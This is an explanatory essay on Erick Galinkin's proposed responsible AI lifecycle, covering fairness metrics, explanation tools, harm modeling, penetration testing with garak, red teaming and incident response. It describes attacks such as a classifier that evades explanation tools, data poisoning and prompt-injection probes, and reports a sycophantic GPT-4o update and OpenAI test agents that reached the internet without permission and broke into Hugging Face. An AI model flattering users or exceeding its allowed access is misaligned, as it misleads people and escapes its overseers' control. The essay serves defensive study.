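# Erick Galinkin's "Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle: Lessons From Information Security"

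## Why the paper turns to information security

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle: Lessons From Information Security* is a 2022 paper by the security researcher Erick Galinkin. He proposes a five-step procedure for building AI systems that do less harm, modeled on how software companies reduce security bugs. By an AI system, he means a product or service that uses AI as a decision-making component, including the data handling and the ordinary software around the model. The paper contains no experiments. Galinkin supports his proposal by arguing that the usual remedies for harmful AI are weaker than they look, and by drawing a comparison with information security, the field concerned with protecting computers and data from attackers.

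Galinkin came to responsible AI from a background in security. *AI and Your Attack Surface*, the security company Rapid7's announcement of a talk he gave for it, lists malware analysis and vulnerability discovery in his background and gives his title as Principal Artificial Intelligence Researcher. According to NVIDIA's *Erick Galinkin*, he led Rapid7's AI research team and later moved to NVIDIA, the chip maker, to work on the security of large language models.

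Galinkin is the paper's only author. He posted it to the preprint server arXiv on March 6, 2022, in the format of that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES '22), which met in Oxford in August. No record shows that it appeared there. It is not in the official program from AIES (2022) or in the proceedings contents in *AIES 2022* from dblp, a computer science bibliography, and dblp's *Erick Galinkin* lists it only as a preprint. These records don't show whether he submitted it.

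In a 2020 workshop paper, *Green Lighting ML*, Galinkin and Abhishek Gupta, of Microsoft and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, asked why developers were slow to adopt the well-known templates that researchers had published for documenting models and datasets. They guessed that such documents are "too onerous to create in practice", because people have to write them by hand and get little in return. They proposed automated checks inside the tools developers already use, with simple pass-or-fail indicators like those programmers trust when they judge other software. They did not test the guess or build the tool. The 2022 procedure still depends on much manual documentation, and Galinkin again leaves automation to future work.

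### What counts as harm

Galinkin divides harms into two kinds. Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities according to group membership. Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which was biased against women, is a clear example. Representational harm reinforces the subordination of a group because of its identity. Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which critics accused of a "male gaze", is closer to representational harm.

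The other division concerns who causes the harm. A system can harm its users directly ("system-on-user"), or one user can harm others through it ("user-on-user"), for instance by feeding corrupted data to a model that keeps learning from what people send it. The link to security is clearest in the second case, since a fairness audit of an untampered model would miss the saboteur. The labels fit some of Galinkin's own examples badly, because a defendant scored by a bail algorithm or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is not a user of the system.

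### Fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, such as the share of each group that it wrongly labels high-risk. Legislators and the public have embraced such metrics, but Galinkin objects that the metrics rarely remove all of the harm a system does and are computationally difficult to build into training. Developers must also choose which metric to use, and the best evidence on that choice is a theorem.

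Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that each sound like fairness. Calibration means that, within each group, 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to be positive cases. The other two, called balance conditions, require that positive cases get the same average score in every group, and that negative cases do too. All three can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of positive cases.

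A little algebra shows why. Suppose a fraction μ of a group will be arrested again. Let y be the average score of those people and x the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration forces the group's overall average score to equal μ, so

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ, or x = (1 − y) · μ/(1 − μ).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the rate is one half in one group and one fifth in the other, x must equal both 1 − y and (1 − y)/4. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

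The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for risk of reoffending, is an example. Critics showed that it violated the balance conditions, and defenders replied that it was well calibrated. More computing power can't resolve the conflict, and the theorem applies equally to human judges. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a metric will certify a system as fair. It is also a problem for Galinkin's own framework, because a team hunting for harms still has to decide which disparities count.

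The argument from computational difficulty is weaker. Some fairness problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that no known fast method handles every instance. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that when base rates are equal and everyone with the same recorded features must receive the same score, deciding whether a fair and informative scoring exists is NP-complete. But this result applies only to a narrow case. Measuring a finished model's error rates by group takes one pass through the test data, and even some optimization problems are easy. *Fair Representation* (2021) reduces three problems about gaps between groups to linear programs with 32 variables, which standard methods solve efficiently.

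One of Galinkin's examples is wrong. He describes finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game as PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class for which no efficient algorithm is known. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), the longer version of the result he cites, Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-completeness for general two-player games, which need not be zero-sum. They also state that the zero-sum case can be solved in polynomial time by linear programming.

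Galinkin's mistake is close to a reasonable concern about computation. The fairness method at issue comes from Zhang and Shah's *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, which aims to share resources so that the worst-off participant does as well as possible. They treated this as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a complete plan of action and the other picks the participant whose payoff counts. A plan specifies one action for every possible situation, so with two actions and 100 situations there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of its payoff table, but the table is enormous, so Zhang and Shah solved a small part of the game and enlarged it step by step. The computational burden Galinkin worried about can therefore be real, but it comes from the size of the problem, and sharing factory resources is quite different from training a hiring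 model.

### Explanations that mislead

If a metric cannot settle whether a system is fair, one might instead examine how the system reaches its decisions. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly. For the rest, developers use tools that explain decisions after the fact. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, alter the input behind a single decision in many small ways and use the changes in output to estimate how much each feature contributed.

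Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found a way to exploit this. The altered inputs look unlike real records, so a dishonest developer can train a detector to tell them apart and then build a two-faced classifier:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased model and ψ a harmless one. In one test on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, f labeled people by race alone. It discriminated against real people, while the tools mostly received ψ's outputs and produced explanations based on innocuous features. This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on explanations from a company with something to hide, but it does not show that the tools mislead an honest developer.

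Evidence on honest use comes from experiments with people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 participants judge beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled, so explanations left people no more accurate overall than seeing only the AI's stated confidence did.

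Galinkin went further in a companion paper, *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), which he finished three days after the first. He concluded that adopting current explanation methods "may actually be worse than simply not using them", and called the human in the loop "nothing more than a security blanket". The experiment by Bansal's team supports a weaker claim, since its explanations neither helped nor hurt overall. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a chatbot and again found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Clickable sources and visible contradictions within an explanation, however, made people less likely to follow wrong answers.

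None of this is much of an argument against models that are simple from the start. Galinkin objects to those mainly because "interpretable" has no agreed meaning, a point he takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. His companion paper includes evidence in their favor, from a study in which participants tried to edit hotel reviews to lower a language model's confidence in its classification. Explanations of individual decisions gave participants no additional help, but a simple linear model that imitated the language model did help them.

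### From proof to process

Software engineers face a similar problem. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program does what its specification requires, gives them the strongest assurance, but few teams use it because writing the proofs by hand has taken too much work. Security teams therefore use less laborious checks at every stage of development and prepare for the problems those checks miss. Galinkin's central proposal is to treat harm from AI the same way, by continually searching for problems and planning for failure instead of seeking proof that a system is fair.

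The paper's premise about the cost of formal verification holds less well now than it did in 2022. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent proved the correctness of one stage of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run. Researchers guided the agent and reviewed its work but wrote none of the formal proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports a method that gives entire lemmas to a general-purpose agent to prove. Verification nonetheless "remains rare in production systems", according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

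Even if proofs were easier to produce, they would not make it possible to certify a system as fair. A proof establishes only that a program matches its specification, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that careful review of specifications matters more than ever now that AI can supply the proofs. Nobody has specified what it means for a hiring system to demean no one as precisely as an engineer can specify what a sorting routine should do, and the conflict among Kleinberg's three conditions suggests that a complete specification may be impossible. The analogy with information security therefore still holds, but for a different reason from the one Galinkin gives.

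### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

Galinkin models his procedure on the secure development lifecycle, a set of security checks built into each stage of making software. Microsoft's version, the best known, grew out of an email that Bill Gates sent to staff in January 2002, and the company first applied the ideas to Windows Server 2003, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. Developers model likely threats during design, scan code automatically as they write it, and hold a concentrated period of review and testing. An independent team then conducts a final security review before release, according to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

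Microsoft's early numbers looked excellent. The company counted 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on the market and 9 for Windows Server 2003 over the same span, a 78% drop. It also reported 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the new server's first year, so the size of the improvement depends on whether one counts bulletins or vulnerabilities. For the database SQL Server 2000, the count fell from 13 bulletins in the 15 months before a major update to 3 in the 15 months after.

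Critics at the time questioned how the vulnerabilities were counted. The "important" rating did not exist when Windows 2000 came out, and Microsoft explained in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the older bulletins on the newer scale. That was a reasonable fix, but it meant that Microsoft had assigned both sets of ratings in its own comparison.

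There are larger doubts about whether the new process caused the fall in serious bulletins. Windows Server 2003 was already in beta release when the security push began, so its record cannot test a full lifecycle. Developers had also switched off less-used services by default, and Howard (2003) pointed out in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* that this makes bugs in those services much harder to exploit. That is good security practice, but it could account for part of the fall even if programmers made as many mistakes as before. The SQL Server figures compare the same product at two ages, and people may already have found its easier bugs by the later one. Bulletins also record only the flaws that someone found and Microsoft announced. Michael Howard, who promoted the process at Microsoft, was careful to avoid conclusive claims, according to eWeek's *Microsoft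 Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

The counts make it plausible that steady attention to security reduces serious vulnerabilities. But they don't show how much each step contributed, and they are not direct evidence about discrimination or other social harms, because no one issues bulletins about those harms.

### The five steps

Galinkin's lifecycle runs alongside a team's existing work. It begins with planning and review, before anyone writes new code, and continues with a design review of the whole system. The team then uses harm modeling and penetration testing to look for ways the system could hurt people, and incident response to deal with harm when it happens. What the team learns goes back into planning, where the cycle can end if the team decides not to use AI at all.

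## Finding possible harms: review, harm modeling and penetration testing

### Planning and review

Planning and review applies to repairing an old system as well as designing a new one. Galinkin asks the team to review what it has learned from this system and others, then set out the steps the new work will need. The team also plans what it would do if it had to switch the system off. It records its plans in writing, along with earlier findings, lessons from past incidents and any arrangements that must be in place before development starts. Galinkin does not say who should take part.

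The biggest question at this stage is whether to use AI at all. Galinkin wants teams to compare every proposed system with the option of doing without it. But on its first pass, a team has to decide before it has examined a design or listed the ways the system might hurt people. It will know more on the second pass, but by then it may already have released the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles the timing better in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it has begun to revise. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organization first "maps" a system's purpose, users, benefits and possible harms, then makes an initial "go/no-go decision". NIST does not require a fixed order of work. A team following Galinkin could get much the same benefit by outlining the likely harms during planning and reconsidering the decision after harm modeling.

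### Design review

The team ideally holds the design review before deployment, examining how data enters the system, how predictions leave it and what happens to both along the way. Galinkin again doesn't say who should take part, but he gives questions to ask. They are easiest to follow when applied to a filter that blocks malicious websites and programs, which is close to an example he uses later.

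He first asks how the team will notice drift, which happens when the data the system receives comes to differ from its training data. Malware authors keep writing new malware, so a filter's training data goes out of date quickly. He then asks whether someone could use the logs to find a reported bad decision, such as a blocked page that a user says was harmless. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest testing the logs by running the attacks that would hurt the organization most and checking that the resulting records can be traced back to them.

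The remaining questions are about the model's inputs and outputs. The team asks which features the model uses and whether any could cause problems, including those that stand in for information the model lacks. It also asks whether other data sources would help, and what the system does automatically, because a filter that wrongly blocks a page does more damage than one that wrongly shows a warning.

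The team writes down the system's purpose and data sources. If it decides against correcting the data or adjusting the model's scores, it records why. Galinkin expects more mature organizations to add datasheets for their data and model cards for their models, the kind of documentation he had called too onerous in 2020.

Security engineers disagree about whether to review a design before or after modeling the threats to it. Galinkin accepts either order but reviews the design first, because the threats to a system that nobody has designed yet are too broad to list usefully. For example, nobody can foresee that a particular feature will cause trouble in the malware filter before knowing that the filter uses it. Starting with threats, however, lets reviewers examine the design with specific dangers in mind. It also fits what security engineers call "shifting left", which *Adapting cybersecurity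 frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes as designing safety in and tackling problems early in development. And some harms are foreseeable from a system's purpose alone. A bail algorithm, for instance, could discriminate however engineers build it. Writing a short list of harms before the design review and a fuller one afterward would capture most of the advantages of both orders.

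Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) later wrote NIST's own guide to secure AI development, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They cover gathering data, designing, training and evaluating models, and building them into other software. They tell organizations, for example, to protect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as carefully as source code. They leave out deployment and operation. They also address only cybersecurity, so a team could follow all of their advice without asking whether a feature stands in for ethnicity.

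Often one company trains a model, a second builds a product around it and a third buys the product, so each may assume that another has done the checking. Ten of the 28 organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on machine learning services from outside providers, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Galinkin does not address this problem, but Booth and colleagues suggest that the companies agree in advance on who is responsible for each practice.

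### Harm modeling

Security teams use threat modeling to predict who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. Galinkin extends it to harms that users might do to each other or that the system might do to users. He wants stakeholders from across the organization to ask "what if" questions and list possible harms to users and outsiders, with remedies where they can find them.

This work follows the design review and can run alongside training, testing and even deployment. Leaving it until deployment is hard to reconcile with Galinkin's advice to put remedies in place before the system goes live, when they can still prevent harm and require no downtime. A team that follows this advice would finish at least a first version of its list before release.

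Galinkin divides attacks by users into four classes. In a classification-level attack, someone alters an input so that the system misjudges it, without changing the model. For example, a small piece of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign could make a Tesla's cruise control read the limit as 85 mph. Model-level attacks change the model, usually through "poisoning", in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model makes consistent mistakes. Poisoning normally requires access to the data or the model, but a system that keeps learning from its users gives all of them some access.

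System-level attacks damage the system as a whole. An attacker might send inputs designed to consume as much energy and time as possible, or exploit an ordinary software bug to tamper with the model's outputs. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. An attacker can use membership inference to learn whether a particular person's record was in that data, which could expose a diagnosis if everyone in it had the same illness. Model inversion recovers the data itself.

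All four classes involve an attacker, but Galinkin also gives an example of harm without one. EMBER, a public dataset for training malware detectors, describes Windows programs by many features, including the language of the computer on which the author compiled them. A team might conclude that Chinese is a sign of malice and restrict access to Chinese-language websites. Chinese-speaking users would then lose access to legitimate pages and programs, although nobody meant to discriminate against them. Galinkin accepts that the benefits might outweigh this risk, but he wants the team to identify it first.

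Some invented figures illustrate how easily a team could miss the problem. Suppose users make 100,000 visits to legitimate websites:

| Legitimate visits (invented figures) | Number | Share wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To Chinese-language sites | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |
| To other sites | 95,000 | 0.2% | 190 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.39% | 390 |

The filter blocks legitimate Chinese-language visits twenty times as often as other legitimate visits, so they account for more than half of the wrong blocks despite being only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate of 0.39% may seem tolerable because it averages over this difference.

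Ordinary testing might not expose the gap. A random sample of 1,000 legitimate visits would include about 50 to Chinese-language sites. The team would expect two wrong blocks among those 50 and have a 13% chance of seeing none. If it instead tested 1,000 visits of each kind, it would expect 40 wrong blocks among the visits to Chinese-language sites and 2 among the others.

So the procedure still needs the fairness measures that Galinkin criticizes. Harm modeling gives the team a reason to compare these two groups, but the team has to make the comparison to learn how large the gap is. Requiring equal rates of wrong blocking resembles one of Kleinberg's balance conditions, so it can conflict with calibration if malware is more common in one group.

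NIST makes this comparison an explicit task. It asks organizations to evaluate and document fairness and bias as well as security, and to record any risks they cannot measure. Galinkin consults people inside the organization, whereas NIST recommends consulting users, outside experts and affected communities as the organization's tolerance for risk requires. For example, Chinese-speaking users know better than the filter's developers which blocked sites matter to them.

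### Penetration testing

Penetration testing checks the predictions from harm modeling against a real system. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide security work in a similar way. Developers use threat modeling to judge how much damage an attack would do, and an independent team attacks the system to help judge how likely such an attack is.

In an ordinary penetration test, trusted people use a real attacker's techniques to look for weaknesses. In Galinkin's version, testers start when the system is ready for deployment or already running. They look for ways to harm the system or its users, and for harms already latent in the system, such as bias. They need both AI security skills and an understanding of the social setting, a combination he concedes most organizations lack. He does not prescribe a format for their report.

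The testers must attack the full system as deployed, including any lists of allowed or blocked items and any processing before or after the model. Testing the model alone can overstate the harm, because a later step may correct the model's bias, or understate it, because the surrounding software may turn a small change in the input into a much larger effect. In the malware filter, a list of approved Chinese news sites would reduce mistaken blocks, while a rule that blocks a whole domain after one suspicious file could multiply them.

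Galinkin's model for this sort of testing is the "algorithmic bias bounty" that Twitter ran in 2021, a contest to find harms in its image-cropping algorithm. The contest exposed a "bias toward young, pretty white people", according to the Engadget headline he cites. Testers could demonstrate bias even with beauty filters. This test is easy to run because a tester can submit the same face with and without a filter and compare the results without seeing inside the algorithm. Galinkin thinks companies should test their algorithms in this adversarial way, even if only internally.

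### How many organizations test their systems

To show how few organizations are ready for this work, Galinkin writes that "as of 2021" only 3 out of 28 conducted security assessments of their machine learning systems. His source, a set of interviews published in 2020 by Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, does not quite support this. They report whether organizations secured their machine learning systems, and an organization might take some protective measures without ever conducting an assessment. Three said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. In an earlier paper, Gupta and Galinkin described the same result as 22 of 28 doing nothing, which is closer to the source, though some of those 22 may have meant only that they lacked the right tools.

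The result was poor on either reading, especially since 22 of the organizations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare and ten were cybersecurity companies. Only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, who worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, said "This looks futuristic". But the sample was small and included no startups. The interviewers also asked only about malicious attacks, so their results don't show how many organizations looked for bias.

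Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether practice has improved. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 17.3% said their AI systems had been circumvented. Only five people described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of them doubted it was intentional. In one clear case, workers who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling. This was a model-level attack, but a company might never think to include these workers in its threat model.

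The most recent evidence, from *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is more limited. The study surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Those with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. This fits Galinkin's view that testing requires more than one kind of expertise, but a survey of 12 volunteers cannot establish how common these experiences or concerns are.

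### Automating the search with garak

If skilled testers are scarce, software might do part of their work. Galinkin left automation to future work in 2022, but later helped write *garak*, an open-source scanner for language models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modeled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending messages and analyzing the replies.

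A garak "probe" sends a model prompts, sometimes thousands of them, designed to provoke one kind of failure. A "detector" then checks the replies for that failure by searching for keywords or using another model. Some probes try to make a chatbot repeat its training data, continue a slur or obey instructions hidden in a text. Another tries to make it recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish malicious code under one of those names, so the detector checks each recommended name against a public repository.

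Fixed prompts become less useful as developers train models to resist them, so garak can also generate new attacks. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on conversations in which people had provoked other models into toxic replies. In conversation, it drew toxic replies from all seven models it was tested on, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Those seven models are now far out of date, but the result shows that even a weak model can find failures in stronger ones.

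A garak scan that finds no problems does not show that a model is safe. Nobody can list every weakness in advance, and the detectors make mistakes, so Derczynski and colleagues intend garak to support human testers and warn against treating its results as a benchmark. In 2024, all its probes were in English. It also did not test for problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls, so it did not meet Galinkin's own rule about testing the whole system.

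Galinkin has since worked on that gap. In *Inside Offensive AI*, an interview with the podcaster Joe South recorded in 2025, he objected to the term "LLM vulnerability scanner" because a model's output causes damage only when something else acts on it. He had added probes that ask a model to write a malicious script, which an insecure website would run in a visitor's browser. Other probes try to make a server execute hidden commands. He checks whether such an attack has worked by having it create a file with a particular name and then looking for that file.

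These additions bring garak closer to the whole-system rule, but they focus on security. Galinkin told South that getting a model to say a slur is bad but "not a security issue", whereas his 2022 version of penetration testing explicitly included representational harms. garak does have probes for slurs and toxic text, but none of the main probes in the 2024 paper compares a system's error rates across groups. It would therefore be little help in finding the twentyfold gap in the malware filter.

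### Red teaming and the whole-system rule

By 2025 most people called this kind of testing red teaming, a name that comes from military war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the practice has become too narrow, because red teams mostly look for flaws in finished models and neglect how those models behave in products, with real users and other software. Most tests are in English, and most company employees who run them know little about the relevant law, ethics or social history. Kakkad and colleagues cite a related complaint that current exercises serve more as a regulatory check than as a solution to security problems.

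Galinkin's rule would correct part of this, since testers would examine the software around the model as well as the model itself. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to also examine the organization's incentives and the system's effects on society. They want red teams to start earlier and finish later, with work in each of seven stages of a system's life (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement). At inception, for example, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

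Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. During planning, Galinkin already asks whether to use AI, and during design review he examines the architecture. He reserves penetration testing for a system that is nearly or fully deployed. The larger difference is that Majumdar and colleagues want someone to challenge the developers' assumptions at every stage, while Galinkin's early steps could leave a system's proponents to review their own plans. Majumdar and colleagues also cover retirement, when leftover data may still expose people and other systems may still depend on the old one. But they define red teaming so broadly, from questioning a business case to checking that old data is gone, that a company tells the public very little by saying it has red-teamed a system. Galinkin's terms are more informative because each step has its own name.

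Majumdar and colleagues base their critique on published work and do not survey what companies' red teams do. They are also not entirely independent of Galinkin, since Majumdar is a co-author of garak and Gupta co-wrote the 2020 paper. They concede that cybersecurity methods may transfer imperfectly to AI because AI systems behave probabilistically. This matters for penetration testing because a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and grant it on the next, so testers have to repeat each attack many times and report how often it succeeds.

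## Responding when a system has caused harm

Incident response begins when someone finds that a system has hurt people despite the earlier reviews and tests. The news might come from a journalist, a user's complaint or a contest like Twitter's bias bounty. Galinkin borrows the step from security teams, who respond to a break-in by cutting off the attacker's access, repairing the weakness that let them in and making sure they can't return. With a harmful AI system there may be no attacker, so the team must first work out what the harm is and how far it extends.

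Sometimes the harm is obvious, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but the bias in COMPAS and in Amazon's hiring algorithm became clear only through research. Once the team understands the harm, it keeps essential services running, looks for the root cause, and tries to repair both the harm and its cause. It then takes its findings back to planning and review.

### Withdrawing, limiting or keeping the system

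In many cases the team takes the system out of service while it investigates. The extent of the shutdown depends on how severe the harm is. After a self-driving car strikes someone, the company might suspend self-driving across the whole fleet or restrict where the cars may drive themselves. A court can suspend a discriminatory sentencing tool and let judges work as they did before the tool was introduced. Galinkin thinks Twitter's image cropper could stay in use despite its "male gaze" and its problems with non-Latin text.

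A team can often foresee whether a system's failure would annoy people, distress them or kill them, so it can take the severity of the harm into account when it plans how to cope without the system.

Suspending a harmful system stops a known harm, but whatever replaces it may do harm too. Judges without a sentencing tool, for example, may be just as biased. Severity alone is also an incomplete guide to how to respond, because a small insult repeated across millions of photographs is harder to dismiss than a single badly cropped one. Galinkin does not say who in the organization has the authority to switch a system off.

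### Finding the root cause

To find the cause, engineers first look at what has changed since the system last worked acceptably. If they updated it on the morning of the incident, they check whether the previous version would have done the same harm. If it would not have, Galinkin recommends an ablation study, in which they remove or replace components to see which changes prevent the harm. For the malware filter, they could restore the old training data, then the old features, then the old blocking rule, and replay the same wrongly blocked visits each time. The findings inform later harm modeling and penetration tests.

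Galinkin does not say what to do if the previous version fails too. The fault may predate that version, or it may come from drift in the data rather than a change to the system. If a tool was biased from the start, it has no acceptable earlier version to be compared with.

Removing one component at a time can also mislead engineers when components interact. Suppose a chatbot's flattery is scored from zero, and a score of 5 or more is unacceptable. If three updates each add 2 points, each is acceptable alone, but together they score 6. Removing any one lowers the score to 4, so all three would appear responsible. If each update added 3 points instead, removing any one would still leave a score of 6, so none would appear responsible. Engineers can avoid this by testing combinations, but ten components have 1,024 combinations, and for a large model each might require a new training run.

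### Repairing the harm and its cause

Galinkin considers a system easier to fix than the damage it has done. Depending on the cause, the team might find better data, add checks before or after the model, or conclude that no safe and fair version is feasible. It might also adjust the scores using multicalibration, a method he suggests that makes scores match actual outcomes within many overlapping groups at once. The team also documents the harm and the remedy so that later projects can avoid the same mistake.

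Compensating people raises questions that engineers cannot settle, such as who is responsible, who pays, and whether anyone owes the victims reparations. Galinkin gives the example of teenagers harmed by the promotion of eating disorders on social media, and he thinks the companies are unlikely to compensate them directly. The questions are even harder for COMPAS, because someone would have to determine which defendants a fairer score would have helped. His only practical advice is that developers should plan for legal claims.

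Public records offer some support for his view. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. They found design changes in 112 cases and compensation in 65 (about 6%). The responsible party made a public statement in 51% of cases, but these included denials as well as apologies. The researchers used a language model to classify most of the incidents, and its labels matched those of human coders for 87% of actions in a test sample, so the counts of rare outcomes are rough. News reports also miss private settlements and unannounced repairs.

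### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account of the failure "relatively thin", but he likened a later one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

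The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users were back on the old model and paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

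OpenAI's response fits Galinkin's advice on continuity well. OpenAI limited the damage with a quick partial fix and then withdrew the update, while people kept using ChatGPT. It was an easy case, though, because a working older version was available.

OpenAI's search for a cause was less complete. The company had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and did not report removing the changes, individually or together, to confirm it.

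According to OpenAI, its release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave their warning too little weight and released the model because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Galinkin's steps would have encouraged the company to look for this harm, but they give no one the power to block a release.

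OpenAI then changed its process, much as Galinkin requires in the return to planning. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks, allow problems with a model's behavior to block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

The account does not cover compensation or efforts to find people who had acted on bad advice. It also gives no estimate of how many users the update harmed, although Galinkin's procedure begins with the scale of the harm. Neowin put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million. If the update had seriously hurt even one in 100,000 of them, it would have hurt 5,000 people.

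### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI faced a more serious incident in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had missed a chance to stop them days earlier. After the agents caused an outage in an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. A team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' actions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Under Galinkin's procedure, the tests would have stayed suspended until the team had found the root cause.

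Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI received an alert from its own monitoring on July 19, connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. It locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first account that it had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research studied why the models had behaved as they did.

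Part of OpenAI's analysis resembled Galinkin's component test. The company measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during the evaluation, then gave it the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, which could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This was good evidence that these additions could serve as a safeguard, but it did not explain how the model had acquired the tendency.

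The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the alert on July 19. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. They could therefore say little about whether the company's incident response had worked.

On July 28, METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation, in which independent researchers would run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The most thorough inquiries would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behavior changed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Removing training data in this way applies Galinkin's ablation study to training. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or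 months.

OpenAI has since addressed one gap in Galinkin's procedure by setting clearer rules on who can stop a test or training run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Legal duties to report

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Galinkin's procedure would not change that, since it does not require a company to tell anyone outside. Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some reports, but the authorities need not publish them.

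| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same kinds of serious incident, with possible remedies | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some dangerous deception by models |
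| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
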